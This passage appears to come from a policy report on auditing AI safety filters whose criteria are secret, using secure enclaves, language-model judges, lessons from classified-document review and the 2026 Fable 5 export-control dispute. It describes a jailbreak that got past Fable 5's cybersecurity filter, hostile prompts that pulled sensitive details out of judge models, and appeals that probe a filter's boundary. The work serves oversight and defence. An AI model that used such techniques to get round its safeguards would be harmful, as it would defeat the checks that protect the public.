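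Both parties also need to know what all the code does, but a developer may want to hide the code that runs its filter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) suggests letting the developer black out the sensitive parts. Software then confirms that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### Pilots by AI companies and government institutes

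In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). To avoid risking real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties needed 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds of that.

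In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, on subjects that included chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. The pilots are evidence that organizations can agree to such a test, but the technical report gives no scores for the model.

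The evaluators' protection was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users' secrets as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestations. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, and that outsiders couldn't exactly reproduce the operating system builds. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, which was reasonable for a pilot, but a weapons agency should want to read all the code and use a cloud run by a different company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had already argued that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

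More trials are likely, since NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

### Using a language model as the judge

A simple program can count misses, but comparing a developer's written criteria with an agency's secret list of dangerous topics requires interpreting both texts. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a language model for this kind of task inside a "Trusted Capable Model Environment". The parties agree on the model, its prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the model must retain nothing afterward. In one of their examples, a regulator suspects a company of storing personal data insecurely. The model examines the company's code and database and can output only YES or NO.

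For a safety filter, such a model could report whether the criteria cover every topic on the agency's list and whether any secret rule goes beyond the filter's published purpose. The second check would interest a rival firm that suspects the filter targets it.

The "auditor in a box", an open-source prototype from July 2026, runs an openly available model this way in a real enclave. Two parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, all prompts and code, and the outputs. In the example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The enclave checks that the question is within the agreed scope, classifies the messages and releases totals. A log records signatures, decisions and appeals, but no raw data.

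The prototype demonstrates the procedure, but its developers warn that it doesn't yet protect real secrets. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase plans and uploads. Nobody with a motive to break the system has tried.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, had three small models answer questions in free text about documents that contained sensitive details. Without defenses, hostile questions made two of the models reveal such details every time, and the third 59 percent of the time. Retraining the models and adding others to check and rewrite the answers reduced the rate to between 1 and 3 percent. But if each hostile question had an independent 3 percent chance of success, 20 of them would have a 46 percent chance of revealing something. The true rates are probably higher, because the study counted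 only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. An enclave that holds weapons criteria should therefore give only fixed answers such as yes or no.

The judging model can also be wrong. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a graph-coloring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time. Current models would do far better, but a few lines of ordinary code would always be right. The parties should therefore use code for counting, and should first measure the model's error rate on invented criteria with known gaps.

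### How much a few answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, because it can distinguish only two possibilities. Each further answer can double that number, so 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities, which is enough to identify one secret entry in a catalog of a million.

Exact totals reveal more than yes-or-no answers. The number of misses among 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so two such totals can carry about as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers. A developer could run the test, change how its filter treats one topic and run it again. The difference between the totals would suggest how many of the agency's items concern that topic.

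The simplest defense is to limit the number of tests, perhaps to one for each version of the filter. The program can also report only which of four ranges the miss rate falls in (under 2 percent, 2 to 5 percent, 5 to 10 percent, or higher), so each test reveals at most two bits of information.

Another option is to add random noise to the total. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 misses would typically change the miss rate on 1,000 items by about half a percentage point, which hardly matters to the public but hides the effect of any single item. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes differential privacy, a mathematically calibrated version of this idea, among the tools for outside evaluation. But averaging repeated results reduces the noise. A developer that ran the same test 100 times with new noise each time could work out the exact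 total about two times in three, so the number of tests still needs a limit.

Even with a limit on bits, a single "yes" could confirm that a particular material is on the list, so both sides also need to approve the questions. Information can leak in other ways, such as through response time, which roughly indicates the length of a model's answer. Duddu and He therefore made their models always produce a fixed number of tokens.

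### Appeals against criteria the appellant can't read

The auditor in a box lets a party appeal a mistaken flag. Within a set time, the party can make a small correction to its data, such as fixing a typing error, and show that the flag disappears. It can also propose a second question whose answer explains the problem, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to one of its own products. The enclave evaluates this evidence under prompts that both sides have signed. The prototype's developers argue that if a flag is wrong, evidence against it must exist, so an innocent party can supply it. They think appeals can resolve nearly any dispute, so the classifier can be more sensitive.

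This is plausible when both parties helped write the question, but much less plausible when the criteria are secret. A scientist flagged by a nuclear filter wouldn't know whether the problem was a material, a quantity or a combination of individually harmless facts, so she might send proof of her employment when the reviewers needed something else. She may also lack access to the evidence they need. Perhaps only NNSA knows that a certain detail is harmless, and the reason could be classified.

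Appeals by correction are also risky. Each ruling on an edited request reveals up to one bit about the criteria, and an attacker looking for the filter's boundary would submit the same kind of edits. The prototype logs rejected appeals to expose such attackers, but an honest person guessing at secret criteria would leave a similar record. An edit that removes a flag also doesn't prove that the original request was harmless.

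A better procedure would be to ask every appellant for the same information, such as who they are, what the project is for and who supervises it. The model in the enclave, or a cleared person who has read the criteria, could compare this with the rule that caused the flag and report only whether the flag stands. Even then, successful appeals would be a poor measure of the false-positive rate, because many people who don't know why they were flagged will give up.

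### Trusting the hardware and the software

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine, as well as the chip maker, which controls the certificates and some software that outsiders can't inspect. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel systems that still counted as fully trusted. An attacker with such a key can forge attestations for an unprotected program. The team also broke protections on AMD processors and passed Nvidia's attestation check with an attestation from another computer. The attacker needs physical access and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system. The machine's operator has both, though a remote hacker rarely would.

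Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products promise to prevent, so the parties have to agree on where to keep the machine. The agency's test items are at risk if the developer hosts it, and the filter is at risk if the agency does. Hosting by the agency seems better for classified items, because a developer can retrain a leaked filter but a leaked weapons secret can't be made secret again. Outsiders who don't trust the agency would prefer a neutral site that both sides guard. Running the test on several makers' chips would make it harder to fake a result, but, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable Audits*, a flaw in any one of them could leak the secrets.

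Flaws in the surrounding software can also defeat sound hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe, in a system that uses enclaves to process private messages. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, even without examining the underlying enclave platform. A program that only counts a filter's errors should be much simpler to check, which is a good reason to keep it short.

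### Tying the result to the filter in use

Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way to show users that they are using the model that passed the test. The enclave that serves users loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the published test record, and it signs each answer. For a filter, the hash should also cover the threshold, since a developer could otherwise change what gets blocked without changing the classifier.

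Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary AI chip, mainly because it didn't use an AI chip. Newer AI chips have their own protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this mode also encrypts the links between chips, which allows larger models. Duddu and He cite benchmarks that put the overhead of running a model in an enclave below 7 percent, so a developer could practically keep its filter in one permanently.

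Users would still not know whether some conversations bypass the enclave, as Anthropic's contractor chats bypassed its biology filters. The developers of the auditor in a box suggest having a human auditor with wide access return periodically to confirm that the automated check is still connected to the real system.

### Cost and assurance compared with cryptography

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multiparty computation | Secure enclave |
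|---|---|---|---|
| Must one party hold both secrets? | Yes | No | No |
| Reported computing cost | 72 to 94 times normal (FlashProve) | About 5 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | Less than 7 percent extra |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Yes | Not without an added proof | Yes, if they trust the hardware and its operator |
| What could a serious flaw expose? | The prover's secrets, if the proving software leaks | Either party's secrets | Both parties' secrets, along with the power to forge results |

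When two parties each hold a secret, the main alternative to an enclave is multiparty computation. At five minutes per token, multiparty computation would take about three and a half days to produce 1,000 one-token verdicts, and longer for long test items. An enclave would finish in minutes. The rest of the process mostly takes people's time, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

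The parties could also combine the methods by having the enclave produce a zero-knowledge proof of the count, which would take a few more hours of computing. Outsiders could then verify the count without trusting the chip, though the developer and the agency would still rely on it to keep their secrets.

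## Lessons from the review of classified documents

The US government was filtering documents by secret criteria long before AI. Reviewers read a document before its release and withhold whatever they think would harm national security. They work from classification guides, which list the kinds of information that need protection and are often classified themselves. Auditors, an appeals panel and private researchers have tried to measure how often the reviewers make mistakes.

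### Guides and the people who apply them

Relatively few officials have the authority to decide that a new piece of information is secret. Everyone else with a clearance applies those decisions to the documents they write, much as an AI classifier applies its constitution. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, inspects the documents and the classification guides that record these decisions.

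The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides in fiscal year 2024 and found fault with all but one, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user. One agency had a guide that met the requirements, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. An auditor who read only that guide would have learned very little about what the agency kept secret.

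The inspectors also found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't mean that the document should have been public.

Cleared outsiders also review some of the criteria in advance. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from several departments, must approve each agency's guide to what it may keep secret after 25 years. The panel considers what damage releasing each item would do and whether the item is specific enough, according to its staff's slides for the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The slides also list prohibited reasons for classifying information, such as preventing embarrassment or restraining competition. A similar review of Fable 5's filter for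 AI development could have addressed the suspicion that the filter served Anthropic's commercial interests.

### Secrets that nobody has to declare

Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Nuclear-weapons information is classified without such a decision, because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject. The government interprets this to mean that a weapon design is secret as soon as a physicist works it out, even alone at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the same reasoning would presumably cover a design that a language model pieces together from public sources.

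The best-known test of this idea came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop the article, arguing that the source of the information made no difference and that someone could assemble scattered public facts into a secret that none of them contained. The judge granted an injunction in March.

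Experts disagreed about how much the article revealed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory supported the magazine, pointing to an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Hans Bethe, who had also worked on the bomb, supported the government. A researcher then found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much of the article's information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether a private citizen's ideas can be born secret.

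The case shows that someone without a clearance can use public sources to prove that a fact is already available, which is good evidence that withholding it achieves little. It is harder for them to prove that a new combination of facts is harmless, or even correct. A document may also be public because of an earlier mistake, as the report at Los Alamos was. If a filter blocks a question whose answer is in a library, the filter may be too strict, or the library may have made the answer public by mistake.

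By suing, the government also revealed that Morland was broadly right. The magazine's lawyers got clearances and could read the secret evidence, but they couldn't discuss it with their clients. The editors and Morland had refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish. Anyone who appeals against a filter's secret criteria through a cleared representative would face the same difficulty.

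### Measuring overreach in 2006

Between 1999 and 2006, agencies withdrew at least 25,315 records from public access at the National Archives. They mostly argued that earlier reviewers had released the records by mistake. The historian Matthew Aid complained in December 2005, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) began an audit the next month. It widened the audit after Aid sent 15 examples.

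For the *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), staff at the Information Security Oversight Office sampled 1,353 records withdrawn in five separate efforts. They judged that 64 percent contained information that clearly still qualified as classified, 24 percent had clearly been withdrawn inappropriately and 12 percent were questionable. The last row of the table shows the results recalculated with each effort weighted by the number of records it withdrew.

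| Effort | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents found online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
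| All five, as published | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| All five, weighted | 22,053 | 1,353 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The published figure of 24 percent inappropriate withdrawals is correct for the sample but about twice the weighted estimate for these withdrawals. The Air Force made 80 percent of the withdrawals and had a low error rate, but it supplied only 30 percent of the sample. The auditors also counted all 134 FEMA records as inappropriate, whether or not they contained real secrets, because the agency had broken a rule against reclassifying records it had properly released. If an auditor of an AI filter samples similar numbers of blocked requests from every category, they would need to weight the results by each category's share of all blocked requests. Otherwise a badly written rule that affects few people could dominate the average.

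Both percentages give the share of withheld records that should have been public, not the false-positive rate. That rate must have been tiny, since agencies had declassified more than a billion pages in about ten years.

The sample was also less random than the auditors had planned. They reached only 27 of the 42 boxes they wanted from the State Department files, and when an Air Force box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. They could read the secret records but didn't have the handbook that the CIA's reviewers used, so they relied mainly on a much broader guide.

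CIA reviewers first picked out about half of the State Department records they eventually withdrew, and proposed releasing 32 percent of those in full. The agency instead withheld them all, along with a similar number of unclassified records, to disguise which ones contained the secrets. The safety margin in an AI filter also blocks harmless material on purpose. Readers at the Archives could not have told the decoy records from mistakes, but the auditors could because they saw the records and the CIA acknowledged what it had done.

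Even reviewers with security clearances can reach very different conclusions depending on what they ask. The auditors rated 98 percent of the sampled Kennedy Library withdrawals as appropriate. Yet by then the agencies concerned had ruled on 466 of the library's 816 withdrawn records and approved at least 270 of those 466 for release in full. The results probably differ because the auditors asked whether a record could still qualify as secret, while the agencies asked whether it needed to be. An audit of an AI safety filter could hide a lot of overreach if the auditors asked only the first, more lenient question.

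The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the results as a snapshot of classification across the government. The results suggest a wider problem, but the 24 percent figure can't be applied to other secrets, because the audit covered old records that had already been public and that someone had gone looking for. As a result of the audit, agencies agreed to tell the public how many records they withdrew, and the Archives began publishing the totals in its *Quarterly Report of Withdrawals of Previously Declassified Records*.

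### Appeals and the people who file them

If an agency refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). According to the National Archives, the panel ruled on 3,168 documents from 1996 to 2019. It overruled the agency at least partly on 75 percent of them, releasing 998 in full (32 percent) and 1,367 in part (43 percent), and upheld the agency on the other 803. In fiscal year 2024 it ruled on 33 documents and overruled the agency at least partly on 79 percent, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part. The rate varies a lot from year to year, and in fiscal 2019 it was only 53 percent.

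These figures cover only the refusals that researchers appealed, so they don't show that three-quarters of the government's secrets are unjustified. Suppose agencies refuse to release 10,000 documents and are wrong about 1,000 of them. If researchers appeal 300 of the wrong refusals and 100 of the correct ones, a panel that makes no mistakes will reverse 75 percent of the refusals it reviews, although only 10 percent of all refusals were wrong.

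Appellants seem to choose their cases well. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals. From 2015 to 2019, the panel released at least part of 70 of the 73 documents that Michael Ravnitzky had appealed, and 227 of Peter Pesavento's 244. The Archives listed these two because they had received the most material, so other appellants probably did less well. The panel's staff also choose which appeals to move forward, and may favor new issues and first-time appellants. Some information stops needing protection while an appeal is pending, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the original refusal was wrong.

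In fiscal 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals, and staff closed another 44 without a ruling. About 1,200 were pending, which would take the panel about 86 years to decide at 14 a year. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the backlog to agencies that missed their own deadlines.

Reversals also did little to prevent further mistakes. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) argued that agencies could not learn from the panel because it published no real opinions explaining its reasoning. Under rules issued in August 2026, the panel's staff will look for cases that can settle a whole category of appeals and will check that agencies have updated their guides. Similarly, after a successful appeal, a developer could correct its criteria or retrain its classifier instead of only unblocking one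 user.

### Looking for what got through

Appeals don't reveal which secret documents were released by mistake, because nobody complains about receiving one. The only way to find these mistakes is to review released material again. In 2002, experienced reviewers rechecked nearly 200,000 pages at the Kennedy Library and flagged 405 documents. By 2006, the agencies concerned had ruled on 399 of them and found that 80 still contained classified information. About four in five of the 399 were false alarms, even with expert reviewers, because mistaken releases were so rare.

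Secrecy can itself cause sensitive material to be missed. According to the 2006 audit, some intelligence records had been released partly because the sources and methods involved were so secret that reviewers didn't recognize them. NNSA would create the same kind of gap in the nuclear filter if it left its most sensitive indicators off the list it gave Anthropic.

Airport security has a more direct way to measure misses. Too few real attackers pass through checkpoints to calculate a miss rate, so the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sends undercover testers through with prohibited items. The screeners don't know about the test, and the testers know exactly what they are carrying, so no one has to argue about whether an undetected item was dangerous.

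In November 2015 the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that auditors with no special training had carried out tests at eight airports. He called the results troubling but did not give a failure rate. That June, ABC News had reported that undercover testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts. If that is right, the miss rate was 96 percent, with a plausible range of about 88 to 99 percent. After another round of tests in 2017, the inspector general published a short summary that identified weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, and made eight recommendations. The number of tests, the airports and the results stayed secret.

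The inspector general had good reason to withhold the details, and perhaps even the overall miss rate for a while, since a very high rate could encourage an attacker. But without any overall rates, the public could not tell whether screening had improved between the two rounds. Officials could have published the old rate once they had fixed the worst problems.

Covert tests would work particularly well for AI filters that only flag conversations, because users can't see the flags. A cleared tester could send concerning requests from ordinary accounts over several weeks, then ask the developer for its list of flagged conversations and check which of the test conversations are missing. Anthropic's red teamers did something like this by accident when they set off the nuclear filter without knowing it was running. The developer would have to commit to its list before learning which accounts belonged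 to the tester; otherwise it could add the missing flags afterward.

### Patents held back by an unpublished list

The government also screens private inventions before they become public. *Patent Security Reviews*, from the Defense Department's technology security agency (DTSA), describes how the patent office looks for applications with national security implications and passes them to defense agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts, which is one year unless an agency renews it.

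Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year and rescinded 40, less than 1 percent of those in force when the year began. The annual renewal therefore does little to end old orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives only about 50 orders a year among 600,000 applications, but that figure seems out of date, since it fits 2020, when there were 45 new orders.

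The published totals show that new orders rose from 125 in 2023 to 356 in 2024, an increase few people would otherwise have noticed. They don't show why. Inventors may have filed more military applications, or officials may have lengthened the list or applied it more strictly. A jump in the number of requests that an AI filter blocks would be just as ambiguous.

Outsiders can't check whether the list changed, because the government has refused to release the current version. Ravnitzky did obtain a version from 1971. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it called for review of solar power generators that were more than 20 percent efficient. That figure was ambitious at the time, but ordinary rooftop panels now exceed it. The old list shows that the criteria once covered much more than weapons, and that a fixed threshold can end up covering ordinary technology if nobody updates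 it.

Some of the inventions have also become public. A freedom of information request produced a list of orders rescinded in 2005 and 2006, and *Patents Awarded to Formerly Secret Inventions* (Aftergood, 2015) described three patents that the government granted decades after the inventors applied. One, for a laser tracking system, dated from 1989. These cases can't show how much overreach there is today, because the government chose which orders to lift. The least justified orders could be among the first it lifted or among those nobody has looked at for years.

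### Auditing a filter that keeps changing

The 2006 auditors needed almost four months, which did little harm because the records stayed the same while they worked. An AI filter could change many times in four months, and GPT-5.5's score on BioTIER got much worse within weeks. Attackers also adapt by rewording their requests to get past a filter, a problem that reviewers of archived documents did not face.

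A developer could replace the single large audit with a small one every week. Cleared reviewers from outside the team that runs the filter might check 100 randomly chosen blocked requests each week, or 1,300 in three months, about the size of the 2006 sample. If they found 10 wrong blocks in one week, the true share could be from about 5 to 17 percent, so one week's audit would reveal only a large change. The weekly totals would still show roughly when the filter got worse, and the developer could publish them without describing any request. To learn about harmful requests the filter misses, the reviewers would need a separate sample of unblocked requests, along with covert tests.

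Software is also easier to retest than human reviewers, because a developer can run every new version on requests that reviewers have already labeled. People would have to reread thousands of old documents and forget their earlier decisions. Testing software this way would show whether a new version handles old requests worse, but it would not catch a new kind of attack.

How long a developer withholds its criteria would have to depend on the subject. Ordinary classified records can become public after 25 years because most secrets lose their importance, but Restricted Data about nuclear weapons has no such deadline because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. So a developer might never be able to publish precise nuclear criteria. It could publish some cybersecurity criteria once software makers had fixed the relevant flaws, and it could publish rules it had dropped for being too broad even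 sooner. For example, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology rules in August 2026, and publishing the parts that blocked school biology would give an attacker almost no help.

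## Export controls and the dispute over Fable 5

Officials who control exports work mostly from public criteria, unlike the reviewers who decide what to declassify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology that may need a license for export. But BIS can restrict something that isn't on the list by sending a private letter to a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 with such a letter, after researchers reported a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. For more than two weeks, outsiders had to judge the dispute over the filter with very little of the evidence.

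### Public rules and private letters

An exporter who is unsure how an item is classified can ask BIS for a formal ruling. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the exporter submits technical specifications and proposes a classification. BIS replies with the item's number on the list or confirms that the list doesn't describe it. The exporter can also ask whether a particular sale needs a license or is likely to get one, although the answer doesn't commit BIS to granting a license.

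The department keeps information about license applications confidential unless a senior official approves its release. Outsiders can read the criteria, but this confidentiality makes it hard to see how consistently officials apply them. When a filter's criteria are secret, outsiders can't read them but can still collect the filter's decisions by sending it requests.

The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export license applications. Even a ruling that a component is not "specially designed" for a controlled use can require agreement among Commerce, State and Defense.

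BIS can avoid most of this with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. The regulation BIS used in the Fable 5 case allows such letters when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or a few other countries. BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it issued a public rule on the same subject. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer's objection that a company may get a letter when its competitor doesn't.

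The courts offer limited protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to invite comments on new rules and allows judges to overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress had already exempted the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review in 1979, according to the National Academies. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide whether BIS had good enough evidence, which was the main question about Fable 5.

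### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its cybersecurity filter, and their report reached the government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

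On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

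Lutnick partly relented on June 26, allowing a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 but reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity filter.

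The government never publicly explained its legal reasoning, but Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on the rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. The essay also gives two reasons to doubt that using a model over the internet is an export: the user never receives the model itself, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

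Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. He thinks some dangerous answers could count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items. On this view, though, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers, so the legal case for the ban depends partly on the filters' miss rate.

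No court decided either point. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### What each party had seen

| Party | Evidence it had | Public position |
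|---|---|---|
| US government | Amazon's findings and, by its own account, an independent assessment | The jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Sacks) |
| Anthropic | Verbal evidence from the government, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order | The findings were minor, and other models could match them |
| Katie Moussouris, security expert | The report, which Anthropic had shown her | The model had done ordinary defensive work |
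| Dozens of security professionals who signed an open letter | Their own experience with AI models, and public accounts | Fable 5 had no unique hacking ability |
| Four members of Congress from both parties | Public accounts and conversations with experts | The government should explain its criteria and evidence |

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, which showed what the government had ordered. The letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

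Anthropic's account was more detailed, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement did not mention this, which is the part of Amazon's findings most likely to worry a government.

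Anthropic also reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new.

It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless. According to Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Luta Security), the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If every model can find a flaw, the test can't show whether the jailbreak would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has. A better test would use tasks that weaker models fail but Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, completes. If the jailbroken Fable 5 failed 50 out of 50 such tasks, a tester could be 95 percent confident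 that it would succeed on fewer than about 6 percent of similar ones. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but didn't say whether it had run a test like this.

Moussouris was well qualified to judge the report, having set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She concluded that Anthropic couldn't remove the behavior without making the model worse at defending software. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She acknowledged that the colleagues who signed the open letter had not read it. Their letter, described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, is useful evidence about what other models can do, but it can't confirm her interpretation of the report.

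### A miss or an intrusion into the margin

Part of the disagreement is about criteria. After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list, in four categories, of what the cybersecurity filter should block.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
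| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic said the reported jailbreak had reached only the safety margin. That fits the vulnerabilities, which other models could find. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because the list classes exploit development as high-risk even if other models can do it. The filter missed something its criteria restrict if the demonstration counts as exploit development, but let through legitimate work if it counts as a defender's test, as Moussouris's account suggests. An outsider would need to see the code to decide which it was, and might still find it hard to tell.

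The list is an improvement for outsiders, who can now count every blocked debugging question as a false positive under Anthropic's own criteria. But some of the criteria depend on other companies' products. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a request in the high-risk category today may belong in the low-risk one after a competitor's next release.

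### The new filter's results

Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. It published three results, but none in enough detail for outsiders to check.

| Published result | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases | The number of attempts, and the block rate for variations on the technique |
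| It flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging | The false-positive rates of the old and new filters on the same requests |
| CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Who tested them, for how long, with what access, and the best jailbreak they found |

The number of attempts matters because it determines how precisely a test measures the filter's miss rate. One successful attack in 200 attempts and 50 in 10,000 both give a block rate of 99.5 percent, but the first result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 2.8 percent, while the second limits it to about 0.7 percent. Even with a miss rate of 1 percent, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent attempts. Anthropic said that in the rare cases where the filter fails, the answers aren't detailed enough to help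 an attacker. If so, the misses matter little, but that claim also depends on an assessment nobody else has seen.

Blocking one known technique at a high rate is also easier than resisting new ones, as the later jailbreak of OpenAI's repaired GPT-5.6 showed. Test results on variations that Anthropic hadn't trained on would be much more informative than a more precise measurement of the 99 percent block rate.

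The increase in false alarms could be trivial or serious. If a programmer sends 200 requests a day to Fable 5, a rise of one percentage point would mean two more blocked requests each day. Security workers had already complained at launch that the filter blocked basic defensive tasks. Outsiders could have measured this increase, though not the block rate, by sending the same set of ordinary coding requests before June 12 and again in July.

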